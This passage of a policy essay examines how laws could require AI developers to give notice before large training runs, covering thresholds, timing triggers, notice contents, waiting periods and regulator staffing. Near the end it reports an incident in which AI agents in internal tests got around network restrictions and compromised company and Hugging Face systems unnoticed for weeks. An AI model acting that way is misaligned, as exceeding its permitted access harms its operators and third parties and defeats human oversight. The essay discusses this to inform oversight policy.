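- It need not count safety tests, because these do not make the model more capable.
- It need not count experiments that help only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as research into better training techniques.
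- It need not count the original training of a large model that it uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The exclusion for distillation is harmless if the large model's own training run required a notice. In the EU, that run may not have required one, because the Act might not cover a model that stays inside the company. A developer could then train a very large internal model, use it to teach a smaller one below the threshold, and sell only the smaller one. The Commission would receive no notice of either model on the narrow reading of the Act. A rule that covers internal models would close this gap without changing how training compute is counted.

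Experiments are harder to deal with because they can use a lot of compute. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, says a company needs them to be sure its methods are right before it pays for a large run. One alternative is to count all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities over a period, instead of adding up single runs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to sort a company's work for this purpose. They would rather include some harmless work than let companies relabel research that matters, and would ignore activities that use little compute.

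A rule that restricts AI development needs a definition that holds up when a company has billions of dollars at stake. A notice rule could use a simpler measure, such as each developer's total compute for the year. Officials could see from the total that a company was doing a great deal of research even if no single run was large, but they would learn less about when the next powerful model was coming.

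### Thresholds based on the developer

A rule can also depend on the company's size, as in merger law. The FRONTIER Act combines company size with compute, since its tests of revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Companies recalculate both figures on the first day of each month.

The spending figure includes the costs of training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. It therefore reflects much of the experimental work that a count of one model's operations leaves out. It is also harder to manipulate from one run to the next. A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, much as drug makers priced some purchases just below the merger threshold, but it can't easily hide three years of spending from its own auditors.

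The main weakness of the law's definition of a large developer is that it requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and spent it all on training would not qualify if it had not yet sold anything. This is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, since a model can be dangerous before it earns money. A notice rule should cover developers with high spending even if they have no revenue.

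Spending only measures what a company has already done, though, and a single run can cost far less than $1 billion. The writer Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, although it expected later models to be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). A newcomer with a good method could therefore train a strong model long before it had spent $1 billion. A threshold based on company size alone would miss that newcomer, and would also cover large companies that train nothing dangerous.

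The bill adds together the figures of a company and its affiliates, so that a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its business. But it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out subsidiaries the company owns directly, probably by mistake. A drafter who copies the provision should cover direct control too.

A developer test is probably best used to add runs to the notification requirement rather than to exempt them. A company of any size would file if its run passed the compute threshold. A company that had spent more than a set amount on AI would also report its largest planned runs below the compute threshold. The regulator would then hear about efficient models from the companies most likely to make them, and an ordinary start-up would have nothing to file.

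### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Capability is the most natural threshold, since people worry about what a model can do. But a developer can only forecast a model's capabilities before training it, just as a scientist can only forecast the effects of altering a virus before doing so. Heim and Koessler therefore reject capability tests as a first filter, though they accept that these tests measure risk better than compute does.

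Pre-training loss partly solves this problem. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. The laboratories would promise not to cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

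Kaplan welcomes shared measures but doubts that loss can serve as a threshold by itself, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 149. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures may not be comparable. A regulator would need a common test set, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

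In the EU, a provider that contests the Act's presumption of systemic risk can offer predicted test results as evidence. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising safeguards doesn't rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and not as proof that there is none. A poor forecast therefore does less harm than it would if the developer's own prediction decided whether it had to file.

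### AI that helps to build its successor

The newest candidate for a notification trigger is the use of AI to develop the next model. If AI systems take over much of the research, a company's models could improve faster than officials or even its own managers expect. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give the government a closer look at that work while a federal task force decides how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

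Requiring disclosure is easier than defining the threshold for it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a proposed ban on AI that improves itself. He asks whether a company would violate it by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or only if the agent ran experiments and chose the best results. The same question would arise under a notice rule. A broad definition would cover almost any use of AI, and a company could avoid a narrow one by having an employee approve each step.

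The EU's method of counting compute is already unclear about experiments run by AI agents. It excludes compute used for experiments that inform only humans, which made sense when people designed the experiments and read the results. If an AI agent does both and then rewrites the training software, the exclusion no longer clearly applies. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a highly automated laboratory might have to count far more than one that relied on people. The Commission should clarify whether the exclusion covers such experiments before a provider has to decide for itself.

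Companies have begun to measure AI's role in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

Outsiders can find it hard to confirm such figures, even with good access. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential methods from competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. A regulator with legal powers could see the material without publishing it, but would still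 have to interpret it.

For now, asking about AI's role in development on the notice works better than using it to decide who must file. A company that has passed a compute or spending threshold can describe how it uses AI in its research, and the regulator can compare answers across filings. If companies' measures of AI's role prove consistent, a legislature could later turn one of them into a threshold.

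## Deciding when a training run counts as planned

A threshold determines which training runs need a notice, but not when the developer must send it. Merging companies can date their plan from a signed agreement, but a developer that trains a model on its own processors has no such document, and its plan takes shape over many months. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to decide when a plan is firm enough to report.

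### How a large run comes about

OpenAI's staff began work on GPT-4.5 about a year before they started to train it, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a company podcast. They already knew that a big new cluster was coming. Six to nine months before the launch, the model's designers were working closely with the designers of the computing systems. An official could have argued that the training run became planned at almost any point in that year.

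Much of the preparation consists of smaller runs. The developer Reflection tested changes to its Beam model on a series of increasingly large models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The full model has 23.4 billion. OpenAI ran "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5, according to a quotation in *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same podcast. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, based on an interview with an Anthropic researcher, reports that useful results go to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the computing power. Trial runs leave dated logs, but these prove only that a company was doing research, because it would have run the same trials even if its managers had later decided against the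 full run.

The developer also needs money and processors, and can get them before anyone has a model in mind. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes teams that get 100 processors for three months and only then decide to train something. Budget approvals, purchase orders and rental contracts all carry dates, and a developer can't easily backdate an order or contract because the supplier has its own copy.

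Shortly before launch, the developer freezes the design. Reflection, for example, put named people in charge of preparing the launch and made a copy of its code to keep unchanged during the run. It then tested the final configuration on fewer processors to check that speed, memory use and loss matched its estimates. Version-control software normally records when engineers make such a copy. That record is good evidence that the plan is finished, but it appears only shortly before launch.

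The launch is the best-documented step, because the software that assigns processors logs it. Reflection's staff also recorded the time of every failure and restart in a shared logbook. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 processors. The main stage of reinforcement learning later took four weeks on about 10,500 processors. That was more than twice as much processor time, so a plan that covered only pre-training would have left out most of the computation.

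### Five possible triggers

The duty to notify could begin at any of five points. Developers don't publish how many large runs they plan and then drop, so the last column is a judgement.

| Trigger | Proof an authority would need | How a developer could avoid or miss it | Abandoned projects it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Emails, presentations or public statements about the run | Write less down, or call the run an option | Most of them |
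| Knowledge that the run will pass the threshold | A compute estimate, and evidence of who had seen it | Put off the estimate, or keep it just below the threshold | Many, if a probable run counts |
| Formal decision | Minutes or a signed approval | Approve the run late, informally or in parts | Those dropped after approval |
| Commitment of resources | A contract, purchase order or internal reservation | Use processors it already has, or reserve them for unnamed work | Few, because backing out costs money |
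| Start of training | The log of the first training job | Call the first weeks a test | Only those dropped during training |

A rule based on stated intention gives the longest warning, and Biden's 2023 order came close to such a rule with the phrase "demonstrating an intent". But researchers often discuss models that nobody funds. A company that talks openly about its ambitions would also owe more notices than a secretive one with the same plans.

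A trigger based on knowledge is harder to manipulate than one based on a decision, which a company can delay by postponing a meeting. The EU uses a knowledge trigger, but a developer can hardly know that a model "will" pass the threshold while its managers might still reject the project. On that strict reading, knowledge can't come before approval, so the test adds little to one based on a decision. If awareness of a high probability were enough, as in the American export rules, the duty could begin when engineers finish a proposal that everyone expects managers to approve. The authority would then have to reconstruct what people expected and when.

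Large companies normally document a formal decision to train a model, but small teams may not. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3, and a team that small can decide in an informal conversation. A large company can also approve half the run at first and the rest only if that half goes well.

Spending gives the authority the best outside evidence that a run is planned. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, would start the process with the developer's report of how much compute it plans to use. It accepts that a company could lie, but argues that spending on this scale is easy to see. That is convincing when a developer orders or rents a new cluster, but less so when it already owns the processors, because it can move them between jobs without buying anything. Reflection's cluster, for example, did other work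 for 1.7 days in the middle of pre-training. Belfield argued in 2025 that a one-gigawatt cluster would really be economical only for a frontier training run. Even if that is right, building one doesn't reveal which run it is for or when it will begin.

The start of training is the easiest event to prove, if the rule defines it. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a job at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, that used 4,864 processors and went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. A rule that treated every startup as a new run would produce many useless notices, while a vague rule would let a developer describe the first few weeks of training as debugging. A notice triggered only by the start of training would also give no advance warning.

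Abandoned projects are probably a smaller problem here than in chemicals, because so few companies would file. BIS expected at most 15 under its 2024 draft. If each filed four plans a year and dropped three, officials would receive 60 notices, 45 of them about runs that never happened. A small office could read that many. A threshold of 10²⁵ would increase the number, but a drafter can still set a fairly early trigger without overwhelming officials.

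### One run under different rules

The company in the earlier example has 50,000 processors, which together perform about 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations a day. On 20 April its managers approve a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training begins on 1 July, passes 10²⁵ operations on about 7 July and 10²⁶ on about 28 August, and ends around 8 September.

| Rule | Notice due | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
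| EU wording, if the provider knows on 20 April | 4 May | 58 days before |
| Notice followed by a 30-day wait | 1 June | 30 days before |
| Duty that begins when training starts | 1 July | The same day |
| Proposed US rule | 15 July | 14 days after |
| EU wording, if the provider knows only once the model passes 10²⁵ | About 21 July | 20 days after |
| Duty that begins when the run passes 10²⁶ | About 28 August | 58 days after |

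The US draft did not define "plans", so whether this run counted as planned is open to argument. According to the text in AGORA, the notice due on 15 April had to list everything planned until 15 October, but the managers approved the run on 20 April. BIS could argue that a proposal so close to approval was already a plan. If the company won that argument, it could leave newly approved runs out of each notice by holding its approval meetings just after the filing date.

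The two EU dates are eleven weeks apart and differ only in when the provider knew. The earlier date matters most for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because the measures required by the AI Act may be harder to put in place after such a release (Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*).

The 30-day wait, which looks like the heaviest burden in the table, delays only developers that decide or file late. It would not delay this company, which has six weeks between approval and 1 June to write the notice and needs the rest of June to prepare anyway.

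### When the plan changes

A training run can far exceed a developer's honest estimate. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, but that later methods can now use a significant amount. Beam's pre-training, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, a third of the EU threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no total for reinforcement learning, but if those 10,500 processors averaged even 12 per cent of their peak speed for four weeks, the model's total passed 10²⁵. Reflection also found that Beam kept improving as reinforcement learning continued, with no sign of levelling off, which gives a developer in that position good reason to train for longer than it planned.

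Budgets can change just as quickly. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that the developer of a small Tamil language model raised its spending cap to $5,000 nineteen minutes after launch. The sum is tiny, but an authority that treated the original budget as a limit on the run would have been wrong.

Most restarts don't change the plan. Beam's pre-training recovered from interruptions 103 times, and half of the time it was running again within about ten minutes. Reflection also deliberately stopped the run before the last fifth of training to install software improvements. Each time, training continued from a saved copy of the model, so officials would have learned nothing from a new notice.

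Starting a run again from the beginning is a different case, as when Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after one trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) attributes the restart to a bug that gave groups of processors the same random seed instead of different ones. The design and purpose stayed the same, so a new notice would be excessive, but the old dates were wrong.

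A cancelled run can leave a usable model behind. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a run that stopped on 29 June 2026 after 64 per cent of its planned steps and never resumed. Its developer kept the partly trained model and studied it. If the example run stopped at the same point, it would leave a model trained with about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold but far above the European one. The training machine and cloud account used for the paper's smaller run no longer exist, so an authority that asked for the logs a year later might find nothing unless the law had required the developer to keep them.

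Under the US draft, a company could have left a cancelled run out of its next quarterly filing, and officials would have had to ask whether it had cancelled or postponed the run.

A rule can also ask for too many updates. One of the staff quoted in *GPT-4.5* said the model's expected finishing date "constantly shifted" during training, from about two years to something more manageable. Requiring a correction each time would make the important changes hard to notice. *Certified Safe* would go further and hold developers to an approved timetable, and missed deadlines could delay the model's final certification. That may suit a licence, but under a notice rule it would encourage developers to give dates so cautious that officials couldn't plan around them.

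### A sample definition

The following text treats a training run as planned once a developer decides to carry it out or commits resources to it, whichever comes first. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 takes the same approach to nuclear plants.

1. A developer plans a covered run when its own records indicate that the run will probably use more training compute than the threshold, and either (a) someone with the authority to start the run has approved it, in writing or otherwise, or (b) the developer has bought, rented or reserved processors mainly for the run.
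2. The developer must notify the authority within 14 days of the earlier event, and always before training starts.
3. The developer must update the notice within five days of deciding or learning that:
   - the run will use over 30 per cent more compute than the notice states;
   - training will start more than 14 days earlier or later than the notice states;
   - it will train the model again from the beginning; or
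   - it has cancelled the run or stopped it for 30 days.
4. If a developer decides or learns that a smaller run will pass the threshold, it must notify the authority within five days, and before the run does so.
5. Training starts when the developer first uses data to adjust the parameters of the model that the run is meant to produce. The developer must send a commencement notice within three days. Resuming from a saved copy is not a new start.
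6. A notice lapses if training has not started within a year.

The 14-day period comes from the EU, the five-day period from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on added activities, and the one-year limit from merger law. The 30 per cent figure matches the accuracy that the European Commission expects of a compute estimate. "Probably" means more likely than not. The phrase "its own records" prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by never making an estimate, since anyone can work out a rough total from the number of processors and the length of the booking.

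The managers approved the example run on 20 April, so the first notice is due by 4 May and the commencement notice by 4 July. If the company had rented the processors for this run on 1 March, the first notice would have been due by 15 March, even though the managers had not yet voted. A team that receives processors before it has a model in mind does not have to file a notice until it has a run to measure against the threshold.

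Suppose instead that the company planned only 9 × 10²⁵ operations and decided on 10 August to continue to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Clause 4 requires a notice by 15 August, about 13 days before the run passes 10²⁶. If the company discovered a serious bug on 20 July and started again, it would update its existing notice by 25 July. If it cancelled the run on 15 June, it would tell officials by 20 June and they could close the file.

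A run approved in parts is harder to classify. A company might approve 6 × 10²⁵ operations in April and the same again in August, and describe the second half as a new idea. The definition covers the run from April if the company's records show that the second half was already probable then, for example because it had booked the processors until September. If the company was still undecided in April, the duty begins in August under clause 4. The authority needs to see the planning documents to tell which case applies.

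The definition works worst for a company that owns its processors and approves the run on 30 June, because its notice could arrive one day before training starts. Reserving the processors internally would trigger the duty earlier, but there may be no reservation, since Li and colleagues describe how a higher-priority job can take over machines from another. Only a minimum wait fixes this. If a 30-day wait were added to clause 2, a company that approved the run and filed notice on 30 June could not start until 30 July. The company would then have a reason to decide earlier, because leaving 50,000 processors idle for a month is expensive.

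## What the notice says and what the regulator does with it

The sample definition determines when a developer must file, but a notice helps officials only if it contains information they can act on. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, and to share with governments the details they couldn't publish. In January 2025, Belfield listed eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run to keep that promise. The same list would suit a compulsory notice.

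### A notice for an invented run

Four of the eight items cover the run's dates, compute, data and the capability the company expects. The other four cover how the company will watch for surprises during training, where the computing cluster is, how the company protects it, and who will test the model.

The one gap in Belfield's list is how the company will use the model internally before release. *Certified Safe* would make developers declare where they plan to deploy a model, so the notice below adds a line on internal use.

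Larkfield, an invented company, plans the run from the earlier examples. Its managers approve the run on 20 April, and the company files this notice on 4 May. Belfield leaves open how much companies should publish, so the last column shows one possible answer.

| Item | What Larkfield writes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Training starts on 1 July and ends about 8 September | Government; the public after release |
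| Compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 processors, at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ per second each | Government; the public after release |
| Data | 30 trillion tokens for a dense model with 500 billion parameters; under 0.1 per cent biological sequences; filters against planted data | Government |
| Expected capability | Better than our current model at finding software flaws; may reach our risk threshold for cyberattacks | Government; the public learns that the model may reach a threshold |
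| Monitoring | Tests after each tenth of training; we pause if a dangerous skill exceeds the forecast | Public in outline |
| Site | One cluster, which we own, on grid power; address attached | A few named officials |
| Security | RAND level 3; plan available at our offices | A few named officials; the public learns whether it meets our commitments |
| Evaluators | Our own team of 12; an outside tester, to be named by 1 June, with six weeks from 9 September | Public |
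| Internal use | Our researchers may use the model for coding from 25 August | Government |

The security entry refers to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not the most capable states. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached level 3, so officials should ask for evidence before accepting the entry.

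### How the items check one another

Belfield suggests comparing the dates, compute, data and expected capability, because they should be in proportion. Larkfield's processors perform about 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the run should take 69 days, which fits the dates. By the usual formula, pre-training takes 6 × 500 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That leaves 3 × 10²⁵ of the run's total for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

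If Larkfield had given 8 August as the end date, the cluster could have performed only 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations by then, little more than half the stated total. An official would ask whether the company had a second cluster or had made a mistake.

Capability is harder to check. Belfield relies on scaling laws, the statistical patterns that link compute and data to performance, but these describe pre-training better than reinforcement learning. A surprising forecast is therefore a good reason to ask a question, though it is weak evidence of dishonesty. Checking the arithmetic also won't catch a careful liar, who would make all the figures agree.

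Some of the most useful comparisons come after training, when officials can see whether the outside testers got their six weeks and whether the forecast was right. A vague notice makes both comparisons harder, so the authority should reject entries such as "appropriate testing".

The authority needs the complete notice, even if the company publishes only part of it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under the framework's transparency rules, the developer would write the report and decide what to leave out to protect security and trade secrets. Khan warns that those categories could cover almost anything, and recommends that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator. The law should specify which lines of a notice become public, so that the company doesn't choose.

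### Recording, asking and preparing

At a minimum, an authority can record the notices it receives. The register then shows how many large runs are planned, who is responsible for each and where it will take place. Officials who learn of a large cluster from another source can check whether its owner has declared a run there.

Regulators can also ask questions. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, and that the "simple" requests were more complicated than their title suggested. A new regulator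 can evidently start asking questions quickly, but judging the answers takes much more work than sending the questions.

The best questions may be about the company's judgements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, but no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Asking before training helps because the company has to commit itself before it knows the results. If Larkfield then raised its threshold for cyberattacks in September, officials would almost certainly notice.

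Larkfield's notice gives officials 18 weeks to prepare tests before training ends. Governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't, but Khan notes that using this knowledge to evaluate models requires security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. If officials waited for the finished model, they would still be arranging access when the company was ready to release it. A national cybersecurity agency can also help protect the cluster during training.

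None of this delays the company, so a notice-only rule is enough for all of it.

### Making the company wait

A waiting period can guarantee officials time to prepare for a planned activity, or it can give them time to object to it. Forbidding an early start is enough to guarantee time to prepare, but to object, officials also need a power they can use before the period ends, such as asking a court for an injunction, as they do with mergers.

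American drug law began with a wait of the second kind. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse the drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness. The example supports moving from one form of rule to another over time, but both changes followed disasters.

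A deadline favours the company if the authority is slow. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed. Where approval is required, a slow authority delays everyone, as scientists waiting for the pathogen review panel have found.

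### From a risk assessment to approval

Between notice and approval, Belfield adds a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is safe. It would cover the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case or carry out the assessment themselves. For the approval step, he cites the approvals that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

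He favors going step by step mainly because he wants the burden to rise with the risk, so that the rules don't slow down harmless runs. He also argues that companies already assess risk when they plan a run, so sharing that work would add little burden. This argument is more convincing for a notice than for a safety case, because a safety case that satisfies a company's managers may be far from satisfying a regulator.

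*Certified Safe* goes further and sets out a full approval system, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a run above 10²⁶ operations would need authorisation from an imaginary Federal AI Administration. The application has five parts:

- the model's full design, its training data and where the company plans to deploy it;
- a timetable, with the number of operations in each stage;
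- predicted test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the company expects;
- the security of every site where the company will train or store the model.

A board of independent experts and agency officials would check the application. During training, the company would test saved copies of the model and compare the scores with its predictions. If the scores fell outside the margin, the company would have to revise its forecast and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could pause the run in an extreme case, for example if the model matched the best in the world after a third of its training and was still improving fast.

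The system gives companies a reason to forecast honestly. A developer pays for security it doesn't need if its forecast is too high and risks a pause if it is too low. A scientist who wants to alter a virus, by contrast, mostly benefits from a modest forecast. However, the developer's incentive depends on trustworthy results from tests the company runs itself.

*Certified Safe* would require approval before training because someone could steal the model, or the company could use it irresponsibly, long before release. It accepts that the system might at first cover only release and add training later, as models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield would start by requiring notice before training. His approach looks better for a government starting now, because notices take little effort and would show officials how reliable the companies' forecasts are. *Certified Safe* says its deepest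 unsolved problems include writing a complete list of safety requirements and finding ways to prove that a model meets them. A regulator that had to approve training runs today would therefore have to refuse many of them or approve them on weak evidence.

### Stops that bind only the companies that accept them

A company can also sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose placing an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own supervisor. The supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set amount of compute. As of October, the researchers knew of no leading developer that had described an outsider with this power.

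A contract is attractive because it needs no new law. Its proponents concede that it binds only the companies that sign it, and that it is weakest when it is most needed, because a company that could lose years of work by stopping might withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They would therefore have cloud providers, insurers and investors make supervision a condition of doing business. This would put pressure on the companies that sign, but it would not bind unwilling ones.

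A company that accepted such a stop alone could also lose its position while its competitors carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do after enough ratifications. This protects the first company to sign, but a few refusals could keep the arrangement from starting. They regard the contract as a way to gain experience until a statute replaces it. A legal duty to give notice could cover the companies that refuse to sign, even if it couldn't make them stop.

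### Objections and replies

The objection that notice requires too much paperwork is the easiest to answer. Larkfield's notice fits on a page, and Belfield is right that a company planning such a run will already have almost all the information. The main exception is the capability forecast, which takes real work to do carefully. An application under *Certified Safe* would be far longer, since the company would have to defend every prediction.

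Companies have better reason to worry about their secrets. They buy or build datasets that competitors may not know exist, and Belfield mentions the allegation that disclosure could also reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. Sending the information only to the government keeps it from competitors and avoids the antitrust problem companies might face if they told one another their plans. The risk of lawsuits would remain if a court could order the government to hand over the notice. A drafter can largely avoid this risk by asking only about data relevant to danger, such as the share of biological sequences, and not about the sources.

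Spies would value a register of every large training run. Belfield replies that the biggest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, because their power supplies are visible from satellites. But satellites can't show when training will end or where security is weak. The authority should therefore store the site and security entries separately from the rest, and read the detailed security plan at the company's offices. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason not to ask for information nobody intends to use.

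The argument about foreign rivals is much stronger against requiring approval than against requiring notice. *Certified Safe* says that no lead in AI lasts longer than a year and treats regulatory delay as one of its hardest problems. It also says that regulators get faster with practice, citing the FDA's median review time for a new drug, which fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But an 11-month review would still use up almost all of a one-year lead. A notice causes no delay, and neither does a 30-day wait if the company files early. Because a rival that steals the model catches up at once, earlier attention to security could even protect a lead.

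Critics can also point out, largely correctly, that nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it exists. Both Belfield and *Certified Safe* therefore propose testing the model during training. Officials can learn from a notice when the first useful tests will be possible, though not what the model will do.

If the danger comes from internal use, a review just before release is too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A notice could have prompted officials to ask beforehand who was watching the network and how they would respond to strange traffic,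 though it probably would not have let officials predict the incident.

### Who would read the notices

The EU unit that enforces the rules on the most advanced models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise this to 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects the present team to act mainly on complaints, without checking companies systematically. For comparison, *Certified Safe* reports that the FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts.

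The American centre that tests AI models is probably weaker still. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million and judged even that too small for the centre's tasks. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

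FedScoop reports that in July, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he couldn't tell exactly what the centre would need. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News quotes critics who fear politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more money. Companies may hesitate to send their most sensitive plans to an office whose chain of command is unclear, so a notice law should name the recipient and limit who else may see the filings.

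The number of staff needed depends heavily on what they do with each notice. The earlier example had 60 notices a year, 15 of them for runs that go ahead. If an official spent two working days on each notice, reading them all would take 120 days, about half of one person's job. If five people instead each spent 30 working days assessing the risks of each plan, the work would take 9,000 days a year, or about 41 full-time staff, more than the entire EU unit. Assessing only the 15 runs that went ahead would take about 10 people, but officials couldn't always tell in advance which runs those would be.

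These assumptions are rough, but the gap is large enough to matter. Existing offices could handle notices and some questions, but they would need many more staff or help from the companies to take on 60 risk assessments. *Certified Safe* suggests letting trusted developers do much of the testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a strong reason for caution. The regulator of the Boeing 737 MAX let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Charging developers fees would be a safer way to save public money, provided the developers had no say over the staff.

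### What would justify a wait

Officials who receive Larkfield's notice can help to protect the cluster, prepare tests and hold the company to its promises, even if they have no power to stop the run. They can also try persuasion. Larkfield can change its security plan fairly cheaply in May, but by September it will have spent most of the money. If the company insists on going ahead, officials can't stop it unless another law lets them, as the FRONTIER Act would in an emergency.

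If a waiting period only guarantees the regulator time to prepare, evidence that many notices arrive just a few days before training would be enough to justify it.

The case for a waiting period in which officials can object depends on whether they can recognise a dangerous training run from its notice. The authority should compare each forecast with the later test results. If the forecasts are little better than guesses, spending another month reading them won't help. The authority should also record every case in which officials found a serious problem, such as weak security, and the company began training before fixing it. Several such cases would be good evidence for a waiting period. The OpenAI incident shows that serious harm can happen before release, but nobody has shown that a month's delay at the start would have prevented it.

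The length of the waiting period should depend on how long a proper review takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. An authority could also time its own reviews. If they usually took 45 days, a 30-day waiting period would be too short.

Nobody has published records like these for AI training. A legislature could begin with a notice-only rule, require the authority to collect those records, and decide after two years whether to add a waiting period. On the assumptions above, it would then have 120 notices and about 30 completed runs to judge from.

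## Checking notices and punishing failures to file

The officials who receive Larkfield's notice need to find out whether its figures are true, whether the company later trains the model it described, and whether any other company has begun a large training run without telling them. A drafter should treat these questions separately, because evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

Officials can check the notice's accuracy before training by asking Larkfield for the managers' approval of 20 April, the compute estimate the managers saw and the internal booking for the processors. If the managers approved twice the compute stated in the notice, the notice was false when the company filed it.

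To check whether the run followed the notice, officials need records that don't exist until training starts. On Larkfield's figures, the run should take about 83 million processor-hours. If the cluster's logs show 120 million, either the processors ran more slowly than forecast or the run was about 44 per cent larger than planned. Measurements of processor speed during training would show which happened. A run that much larger would require an updated notice, because the sample definition requires one for any increase over 30 per cent.

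When a company doesn't file, officials have no notice to check against what it did. They must discover the run some other way, and accurate notices from companies that do file are no evidence about those that don't. Inspectors who visit declared chemical plants have the same problem with secret ones.

### Evidence before the start and after it

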